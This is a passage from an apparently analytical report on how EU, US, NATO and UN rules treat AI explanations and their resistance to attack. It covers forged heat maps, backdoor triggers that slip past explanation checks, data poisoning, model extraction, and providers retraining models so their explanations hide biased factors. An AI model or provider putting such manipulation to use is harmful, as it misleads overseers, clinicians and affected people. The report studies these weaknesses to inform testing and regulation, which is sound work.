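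Wood's argument is probably stronger for someone who has seconds to respond to an incoming missile than for an image analyst who has several minutes and must justify a report to a commander, though even the analyst might gain more from a second photograph than from a heat map over the first.

### When the provider has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) raises a different objection. It considers cases where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, such as a lender and a rejected applicant. A complex model's output usually has no single correct explanation, so the provider can choose one that is hard to challenge, even without attacking any explanation method.

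For example, in the toy X-ray reader from the introduction to Shapley values, feature A contributes 0.30 and feature B contributes 0.50 if the provider adds A first. If the provider adds B first, A contributes 0.60 and B contributes 0.20. Both accounts add up to the same total and describe the model correctly, but they rank the two features in opposite order. If a lender's model behaved like this and A was the applicant's neighbourhood, the lender could, by adding A first, truthfully present B, perhaps income, as the main reason for its decision.

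A regulator could respond by requiring Shapley values, which average over both orders. This removes one choice but leaves others, such as how to divide the data into features and which value to use for a missing feature. The lender could also retrain the model to produce more convenient explanations, as Heo and colleagues did with income predictions.

Giving the recipient's side access to the model is a stronger remedy. Schneider and colleagues recommend that the law guarantee auditors this access. An auditor could then change an applicant's neighbourhood, run the model again and see whether the decision changed. Only six law students explored the bail model, so they provide weak evidence that access helps. But an auditor who can run such tests has less need of the provider's explanation.

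The ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe is a mathematical property of the explanations, so no user study can remove it. It is a much more serious problem when a supplier has to explain a missed pneumothorax to the patient's lawyer than between a hospital and its radiologists, who usually both want the right diagnosis.

### Contesting decisions and holding people responsible

The argument from contestability is that people need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it. Somebody denied bail might learn from an explanation that the court's records list another person's conviction as theirs. They could correct that mistake without understanding the model, even if the explanation was incomplete.

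Bordt and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a provider can leave out the reason the person would most want to challenge. Researchers could test how much explanations help by comparing how many wrong decisions people overturn with and without them, but none of the trials described here measured this. Some supporters would want explanations whatever the result, because they think people have a right to reasons for decisions that affect them, which is a moral and legal claim that a trial can't settle.

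In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Carroll asks whether commanders can remain accountable for life-and-death decisions when they can't see the logic behind the AI's advice. A faithful explanation could help investigators establish why a tool misidentified a vehicle. But they also need to know who tested the tool, who approved it and what the analyst saw, and ordinary records can provide much of that.

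An explanation can also shift blame to the wrong person. After a misdiagnosis, a hospital could say that the heat map over the patient's bones should have warned the clinician. The X-ray trial suggests that such a warning offers clinicians little protection, so blaming them for missing it would understate the responsibility of those who chose and tested the model. Commanders could also be blamed unfairly. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes a lack of clear guidance on how well they must understand the systems they use.

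### Finding faults before deployment

Explanations may be most useful before anyone relies on the system. An engineer looking for faults can examine thousands of cases without time pressure and choose the explanation method. This is how heat maps exposed the classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Similarly, Wood argues that explanations mainly serve designers, and Jabbour calls for researchers to look for biased behaviour before deployment.

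London could reply that ordinary tests can find such faults too. An engineer could have exposed the pneumonia model's age bias by comparing its errors for patients above and below 80, but would first have had to suspect that age mattered. Hundreds of heat maps that highlighted bones could raise that suspicion, and the comparison could then confirm it.

Checking heat maps works less well against deliberate tampering, because they may all look normal if none of the test images contains a backdoor's trigger. A supplier's own explanations are also poor evidence. The law students shown such explanations approved a model that nearly all their colleagues rejected after seeing its rules.

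Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of engineers the same set of models, some with planted faults, and letting only one group use explanations. They could then compare how many faults each group found, how many sound models it wrongly rejected and how long it took. The user studies described here mostly tested people who received an explanation while making a decision, so they largely did not examine how well explanations help engineers find faults in models.

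## What do civilian laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks and to let people interpret their output. These duties are in separate articles, none of which explicitly requires an explanation to withstand an attack. Whether the Act implicitly requires this depends mostly on what counts as an output.

A system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already regulates and that needs an independent check before sale. The X-ray reader belongs to this group because it is a medical device. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, such as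 a hospital or a bank.

The Act doesn't cover systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The aerial-image tool is therefore outside the Act as long as only armed forces use it. If a police force used it, the Act would apply, although only some police uses are high-risk.

### When the duties start

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that should explain those duties were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses and medical devices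 among the regulated products.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells an X-ray reader model in June 2028 can keep selling it after August without meeting the new duties. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

It isn't entirely clear what counts as a significant change. Retraining a network to make its heat maps harder to forge might count, and the company would then have a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed. But medical device law would still apply and could require a fix.

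### Interpretable output and human oversight

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. They must also describe its ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't require a high-risk system to have an explanation method. The provider of the X-ray reader could try to comply with error rates and confidence scores instead of heat maps.

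If the tool has heat maps and the provider knows that they are easy to redraw, the instructions should probably mention this. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's limitations and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its robustness or cybersecurity. But this is only a duty to warn, and whether it covers heat maps is open to interpretation.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* comes closer to protecting the explanation. People who oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, override the system and "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". If an attacker has altered a heat map to highlight the patient's shoulder, a radiologist may misinterpret a correct diagnosis. Arguably, a provider who relies on heat maps to meet Article 14 must therefore make them reasonably hard to forge. But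 the article doesn't mention attacks, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes another passage that supports this interpretation. Under that passage, oversight should reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include cybersecurity. A radiologist would then need a trustworthy explanation most when the other protections had failed.

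Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't require evidence that they can overcome it. In the pneumonia trial, clinicians followed a biased model even when the heat maps showed what was wrong with it, so a provider could meet this duty without making decisions much safer.

### Does Article 15 protect the explanation?

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand efforts by outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned model components, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not mention explanations.

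On a narrow reading, the output is only the prediction. Article 13 supports this reading because it separates the output from information that explains it. The description of hostile inputs also supports it, because an attack that moves the heat map but leaves the diagnosis correct doesn't cause the model to make a mistake, at least in the ordinary sense.

On a broad reading, the heat map is also an output, since the system produces it and displays it to the radiologist. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and a heat map could count as content. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the list of attacks in Article 15 isn't exhaustive. They also emphasise that Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas most research on attacks concerns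 models. A system includes the user interface and any software that processes the model's output, and they argue that each component needs its own assessment. For the X-ray reader, these components would include the software that draws the heat maps.

The broad reading seems to fit the article's purpose better, because a radiologist may act on anything on the screen. But the text is ambiguous, and a provider could defend the narrow reading until a court or a standard rules it out.

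Both readings leave a gap, because Article 15 only covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties". Its duty to resist attacks therefore doesn't prohibit a provider from retraining its own model to hide the influence of race, as researchers did with the income model, though other rules might.

### What Article 15 leaves undefined

Nolte and colleagues found that the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. In the Act, robustness concerns accidental problems such as errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks. If a heat map changes because the hospital bought a new scanner, that is a robustness problem, but if it changes because someone altered the scan, that is a cybersecurity problem.

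The required level of resilience also differs, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental problems but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for accidental problems is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over them. The Act doesn't define either standard numerically. It accepts that some risk will remain, and the acceptable amount depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

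Several other terms are also unclear:

- Systems must perform "consistently", but the Act doesn't specify how much variation is acceptable.
- This must last throughout the "lifecycle", which may or may not include the design phase.
- Providers must address "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. It could mean programming errors or any property of a model that an attacker can exploit.
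- Article 15 requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, for robustness but doesn't mention them for cybersecurity.

The choice of measurement could matter even more for explanations. Nolte and colleagues write that robustness is usually measured by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs. Suppose the X-ray reader diagnoses 94 of 100 scans correctly, and an attacker then alters all the scans so that every heat map moves but every diagnosis stays the same. The tool is still right 94 times, so the test shows no loss of robustness.

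The Omnibus adds a rule that a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. The preamble limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That law doesn't cover medical devices, so the X-ray reader couldn't use the rule, but a credit-scoring program might.

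### The right to an explanation

Articles 13 to 15 mainly concern the organisation that uses a system, while the European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives the people affected a right to an explanation. If someone believes that a deployer's decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must, on request, give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken".

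The right to explanation in Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, and not all of those. A bank's customer can invoke it, but a patient generally can't invoke it over the X-ray reader, because the reader is high-risk as a product rather than under Annex III. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer group, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Such explanations would have to be faithful, but the article doesn't use that word or an equivalent. A forged explanation would presumably not be "meaningful", but the article doesn't require anyone to test beforehand whether an attacker could forge one.

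It is also uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu predates the Omnibus and gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date hasn't changed, so the right seems to be in force.

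But the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions. Taken literally, it means a private lender's current system comes under Article 86 only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. The rules that define which systems are high-risk also don't apply until then. A court might reject this literal reading because the right would be formally in force but have almost no effect.

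### Credit decisions and trade secrets

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase as including "the reasons for a certain result".

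The court took a similar view in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment that she couldn't afford it. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be.

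The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. An agency that described a simpler procedure than the one it used, and left out a factor that mattered, would struggle to meet that requirement. But the ruling doesn't deal with attackers, so it sets no standard for how well an explanation must withstand them.

Information about how different data would have changed the result is a form of counterfactual explanation, and counterfactuals can help attackers copy a model. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case.

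This procedure may also help expose a misleading explanation. A customer who receives only a summary can't compare it with the model, but an authority with access to the protected information might be able to. Schneider and colleagues recommended similar access for auditors. The procedure would work best if the authority could run the model as well as read about it, but the ruling doesn't guarantee this.

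### European standards

The Act leaves most technical details to harmonised standards. They are voluntary, but a provider who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to Nolte and colleagues, the European Commission originally wanted the standards, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, arrived about a year and a half late. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its official listing on 19 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Because it was the first, standards on robustness, cybersecurity and transparency could not have had the same legal status by that date.

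prEN 18281, a draft standard on testing computer vision, was past the early proposal stage. Its public consultation began on 19 March 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's list of drafts open for comment, *Нацрти стандарда на јавној расправи од марта 2026. године* (2026). The draft is relevant to the X-ray reader, but its title refers to "accurate computer vision systems", and an accurate system can still have heat maps that are easy to forge.

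The European standards committee planned to cover transparency and human oversight in one document, accuracy and robustness in another, and cybersecurity in a third. This division follows the Act's structure and could reproduce its gap. The transparency standard might require clear explanations and the cybersecurity standard might require secure predictions, without either requiring secure explanations. A single test requirement in one of the documents would prevent this.

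Outsiders may struggle to see how such choices are made. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in the standards organisations' work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### International and US standards

Standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC also separate robustness from explanation. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical tests. The second part, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. One of its criteria, relevance, concerns how strongly each input influences the output. The standard addresses the network rather than explanations of it, but engineers could adapt the approach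 to explanations because relevance is close to what a feature attribution measures.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes the objectives of explainability and ways to achieve them for different people. It offers guidance but does not set a minimum level of resistance to attack.

The US agency NIST has published voluntary documents on both explainability and AI security. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, has no separate category for attacks that change only the explanation. A company could therefore check an AI system that reads X-rays against every main category and still not test the heat maps that explain its results.

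NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from 2021, approaches the problem from the other side:

1. **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs.
2. **Meaningful:** the intended users can understand them.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

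The third principle is essentially faithfulness. The document acknowledges that attackers can exploit inaccurate explanations, but it doesn't make resistance to attack a separate principle. An invisible change to the input could alter an explanation, as it did with the gradient maps that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked, and both versions could still satisfy the third principle.

### Medical devices and aviation

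Medical devices and aircraft both need approval before use, but the AI Act treats them differently. The Act's main duties will apply directly to high-risk medical devices. For aviation, the Omnibus requires only that the Commission take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. Articles 13, 14, 15 and 86 therefore don't apply directly to an AI system that helps a pilot find the runway.

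| | Medical devices | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives an explanation | Hospitals and clinicians, who must be able to interpret the output | Pilots or controllers during use; engineers, certifiers and accident investigators at other times |
| Evidence of robustness | Performance and security tests, along with clinical evidence | Evidence that the system works throughout a defined range of operating conditions |
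| Updates | The provider can agree some changes in advance | The model stays fixed after approval, and changes need approval |

The aviation column is based mostly on guidance that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published in 2024 for systems that assist or work with people. EASA followed it with a formal proposal in November 2025. The guidance separates the explanations needed during a flight from those needed for development and investigation. This is sensible because an investigator can spend weeks studying a heat map that a pilot about to land would have no time to read.

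In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to ensure that the explanations given to users are valid, which is a more direct requirement for the explanation itself than anything in Article 15. EASA separately asks for an assessment of security threats specific to AI. A certifier could combine the two by testing whether an attacker can make an explanation invalid, but the guidance doesn't clearly require that test.

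The rules for medical devices could still change before August 2028. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already offers equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. If it decides that device law deals with cybersecurity well enough, the broad reading of Article 15 might no longer help the X-ray reader's users.

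Under US law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so adding a heat map to software that reads X-rays doesn't exempt it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A draft FDA guideline from January 2025 lists data poisoning and evasion among the threats that device makers should consider.

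The two sectors differ most in how they handle updates. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a company can submit a plan describing future changes, the tests they must pass and their likely effects. It can then make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision, and its Article 13 requires the instructions to list changes the provider determined in advance. In such a plan, a provider could include retraining against newly discovered attacks and test both the heat maps and the diagnoses.

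EASA's guidance covers models that developers train before approval and then leave unchanged. Because the model doesn't change, an attacker can't corrupt it through data it receives in service, and the explanations come from the same model that the certifiers examined. But if somebody finds a way to forge those explanations, the developer can't install a retrained model until the certifiers approve the change. In the meantime, the operator has to keep using the vulnerable system, restrict it or switch it off.

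## What do armed forces and military agreements require?

The EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so the aerial-image tool comes under the law of armed conflict and the rules of the armed force that uses it. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has published detailed rules for testing such tools. They require testers to assess, in separate kinds of test, whether people can interpret an AI system and whether it withstands attacks. In 2026, the department created a board that can waive many of its testing rules.

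### US principles and the weapons directive

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" is the closest to explainability. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI systems, defines it to mean that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that auditors can check the methods and data sources. Good documentation could satisfy this without explaining any particular output. Security falls under a different principle, "reliable", which calls for testing throughout a system's life.

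Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the weapon must work as expected against enemies who take realistic countermeasures. The aerial tool isn't a weapon, because it flags vehicles and leaves the decision to people. The directive would matter much more if a later version of the tool passed its detections straight to a missile.

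### Interpretability and attacks in the test manual

The manual took effect in December 2024. It covers both operational test and evaluation, which uses realistic users, conditions and threats, and live fire testing. Live fire testing traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see whether it survives, but for AI systems it now includes attacks on the data and the model.

| What testers assess | Type of testing | What it involves |
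|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Operational | How well people can interpret the model's decisions |
| Human-machine integration | Operational | How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | Tests of the model's performance | A measure listed alongside accuracy, precision and recall |
| Resistance to attacks on AI | Live fire | Poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction |

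The manual never requires testers to check whether an explanation holds up under attack, but two passages together come close. One requires testers to assess whether users can interpret the system's actions even when it leaves its expected range of performance. The other requires test plans to allow for conditions that could push it out of that range, such as malicious data poisoning. A careful tester could conclude from these that analysts should try to interpret the output of a poisoned model.

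But an attack that moves the heat map but leaves the detection correct doesn't push the tool's performance outside that range. The tool could also pass the robustness test despite such an attack, since the test is listed among the measures of the model's predictions.

The definition of interpretability has another gap, because it covers whether people can interpret a decision but not whether they do so correctly. The law students who saw misleading summaries of the bail model probably found them easy to interpret. A tester who asked analysts only whether the heat maps made sense could give a high score to a method whose heat maps didn't depend on the model.

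The manual's glossary also defines extraction strangely, as retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques. In security research, extraction usually means copying a model through repeated queries, which explanations can make easier. A tester who followed the glossary literally might never check whether the tool's gradient maps help an enemy copy the model.

Testers could fill most of these gaps, because the manual gives them unusually good access. Programme managers must ensure that testers receive the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers are supposed to help write contracts that give them the trained parameters. With those parameters, they could run white-box attacks on the heat maps. Testers must also keep test data that the developer never sees, so the developer couldn't train the tool to produce good heat maps for the test images.

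For resilience, the manual also requires testers to support monitoring after the system enters service, including automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual doesn't mention monitoring a system's explanations, though testers could include them.

Much of this work would cost less if it were done earlier in development. The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. It recommends testing human-machine teaming, emergent behaviour and calibrated trust (trust that matches how well a system performs), partly to avoid expensive rework. That reason applies strongly to explanations, because protecting them can mean retraining the model and accepting lower accuracy.

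A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. It covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their role. Explanations of these systems would matter less for decisions during a mission and more for developing the systems and investigating their failures.

### Language models in targeting

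The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department intends to add them when the test procedures have matured. Even so, test plans must already account for hallucinations, which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that year's campaign against Iran.

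That is one target every 86 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to check each one, a day's targets would take about 167 hours to check, or seven people working for 24 hours. At that rate, it would be hard to apply the checks that a written rationale needs, although the figure doesn't show how long people spent on each target or how many they rejected. In the earlier example of an analyst's assistant with twelve reports, removing the reports one at a time took 240 runs for a single recommendation. For 1,000 recommendations it would take 240,000 runs, and somebody would have to act on the results.

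On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's attempts to enforce limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, the Pentagon also raised the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This makes it less dependent on any one company, but it may complicate investigations because AI companies differ in how much of a model's reasoning they return. An investigator might have the full text of the reasoning for one recommendation and only a summary for another.

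A test manual for narrow AI therefore covers the aerial tool, whose heat maps an engineer can recalculate, but not the assistant that reads the tool's reports and writes a persuasive rationale. Testing the assistant is arguably more important, because an enemy can plant a false conclusion and the reasons for it in one document.

### The 30-day target

The department's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released in January 2026, requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, but left the details to later guidance. The strategy also created the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a law imposes them.

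*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. According to Kane and Chaudhry, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars is assurance, which means ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows the law and official policy. That phrase covers robustness, but not whether users can understand what the AI does.

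The main argument for speed is military competition, since a model tested for a year may be out of date when soldiers receive it. Kane and Chaudhry partly agree. They call the removal of the old barriers long overdue and argue that success depends more on how widely an armed force uses a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first.

Speed can also improve security, as in the wartime contest over radar. An armed force that can replace a model within a month can also repair one quickly.

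This argument is stronger for a repair than for an entirely new model. Evidence about how well analysts understand the old model's explanations may not apply to the new one. Even the final stage of training changed the heat maps of the chest X-ray networks that Elangovan and Ting studied. Thirty days should be enough to run automated attacks on a new model but leaves little time to recruit analysts, train them and test how they respond to right and wrong advice.

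Kane and Chaudhry mainly criticize the department for removing barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. NSPM-11 didn't identify an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to assurance, and the number of suppliers grew faster than evaluation staff and infrastructure. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and, as of August, had not commented on their status.

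They support their concern about reliability with a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures can't show how often a current assistant would recommend the wrong target, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and tested older models, and because answering factual questions is a different task from summarising reports supplied to the model.

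Kane and Chaudhry's argument about trust is more convincing, although its two warnings seem to conflict. They warn that operators will defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, and also that operators will come to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and stop using it. Both could happen, perhaps to different people or at different times. The West Point experiment offers some support for the second warning, since cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. It also suggests a danger that Kane and Chaudhry don't discuss. If a commander announced that a model had passed its tests, analysts might rely on it more, however brief the tests had been.

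### Which US rules still apply?

It is unclear how much of the older framework is still in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026. It lists the February 2025 guidebook and the general instruction on which the test manual depends. But a listing doesn't establish that either document is still in force, and the log doesn't show whether the 2020 principles or the weapons directive still apply.

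The Department of War has continued to issue testing rules. Its *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February, sets procedures for testing cyber security during development. Such testing could help stop an intruder from replacing a heat map. DOT&E, the office that issued the AI test manual, still describes its work as rigorous and independent evaluation in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March.

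Waivers may matter more than repeals. US law requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive that testing. The law is unlikely to cover language models, though, because a subscription to one is probably not a major weapons programme. The duty to assess interpretability appears to come only from department policy, so the board could presumably waive it for a particular project while the manual remained in force for everyone else. Even before 2026, the director of operational testing could approve exceptions to the manual for the programmes that office oversaw.

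### Europe, NATO and Britain

The European Defence Agency, through which EU countries cooperate on military equipment, published guidance on trustworthy AI in May 2025. An annex to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists risks and, for each, the possible damage, the qualities to measure and the countermeasures.

| Risk | Qualities to measure |
|---|---|
| Evasion attacks | Explainability, reliability |
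| Poisoning attacks | Explainability, reliability |
| Attacks that copy the model or extract its data | Robustness, testability, transparency, resilience |
| Unsuitable model design | Explainability, robustness |
| Rare critical situations | Explainability, robustness, testability, resilience |
| Gradual changes in the input data | Explainability, maintainability, reliability, robustness |

The annex lists explainability and robustness together for three risks, none of which is an attack. It does not list robustness for evasion, although most researchers would measure robustness first. The working group may have meant reliability to include it, but it defines reliability as accurate and predictable performance under a given set of conditions, which an attacker tries to change.

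Pairing evasion with explainability makes some sense. The working group is concerned that a person may struggle to understand why the system misclassified an altered input. A good explanation could help, but only if the attacker hasn't forged the explanation as well.

The annex also lists gradient masking as a defence, although hiding a model's gradients can make it look robust when it isn't. The working group warns that no single defence deals with every weakness and that defences can reduce performance, but not that gradient masking can produce misleading test results. A supplier could follow the guidance in good faith and deliver a tool that resists simple attacks but fails against an adaptive one.

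Other parts of the guidance are more useful. Developers should specify the threat model, include altered images in the training data and keep monitoring the system after deployment. Armed forces should train staff to work with and without the AI, so they keep the skills they need when it fails. This training would make it easier to switch off the aerial tool after suspected tampering.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use. The explainability and traceability principle calls for AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent. The reliability principle calls for testing robustness and security throughout a system's life. An ally could therefore test explainability separately from robustness and security, and reasonably believe that it had followed both principles.

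JSP 936, a November 2024 directive from Britain's Ministry of Defence, sets out how the ministry should apply its five principles for AI. The principle of understanding requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in ways to achieve this. Because it explicitly covers outputs, this principle is more relevant to a heat map than the US principle of traceability is. But the requirement for systems to be robust and secure again falls under a separate principle.

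### Weapons reviews

The law of armed conflict applies whatever policy an armed force has on AI. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

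Whether the aerial tool needs such a review is debatable. A state could argue that the tool only helps analysts sort images. But if commanders routinely choose targets from its output, it is arguably part of a method of warfare, and a review that covered the missile but not the software would miss much of the risk.

A reviewer needs to know how the tool will behave in places where nobody has tested it, and explanations could help. Suppose the tool has learned to recognise military trucks partly by the dirt tracks around them. It would do well on images of an army camp but mistake farm vehicles for military trucks elsewhere. Heat maps that highlighted the tracks might alert the reviewer, who could confirm the problem by comparing the tool's errors on dirt tracks and paved roads. If the supplier had retrained the model to keep its heat maps on the vehicles, the reviewer would lose that warning.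 Article 36 doesn't require explanations, so the value of the review depends largely on what access and evidence the reviewer can demand.

Updates are another problem because a review describes the model that existed at the time. Retraining the aerial tool to protect its heat maps could change which vehicles it flags, and a loss of accuracy as large as some in Noppel's experiments would surely justify a new review. A force that adopted a new model every month could need up to twelve reviews a year for each use.

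### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the same protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one.

A heat map is of limited help in this verification. If it highlights a shadow beside a vehicle, the analyst has a reason to look again. A map that highlights the vehicle itself shows at most which pixels influenced the model, and the vehicle may still be a civilian truck. How much verification is feasible depends on the time and information available. An analyst with several minutes and a second photograph could hardly justify relying on the heat map alone, particularly if the force knew that the map was easy to forge.

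The duty also belongs to people, so an explanation or a confident recommendation from an AI system cannot fulfil it. A language model's rationale might make an attack look carefully considered even if nobody had checked the underlying reports.

### What the UN drafts contain

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Since 2024, its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked from a draft that the chair revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), doesn't contain the words "explainability", "predictability" or "reliability", but several of its provisions cover related ideas.

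| Related idea | Provision | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | States may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires | Prohibition |
| Explainability | States provide understandable interfaces and make sure operators know the weapon's capabilities and limits | Recommendation |
| Reliability | States carry out tests, including realistic simulations | Recommendation |
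| Automation bias | States prevent and mitigate it as far as possible | Recommendation |
| Updates | States review changes with a significant effect on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets | Recommendation |

An interface can be "understandable" without accurately showing what the weapon's software is doing. A screen that shows a clear vehicle label and a confidence score might satisfy the provision without giving any reasons for the label.

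In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that some participants in a January meeting wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Some also objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training rather than requiring them. One delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems.

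The draft also doesn't mention an enemy who tries to deceive the weapon, although the group's 2019 guiding principles referred to safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. A lawyer could still argue that the prohibition covers deception, because it applies to a weapon's effects in the circumstances of its use, which on a battlefield include an enemy. On that reading, a state would have to know how its weapon behaves under attack before using it, but not necessarily how the weapon's explanations behave.

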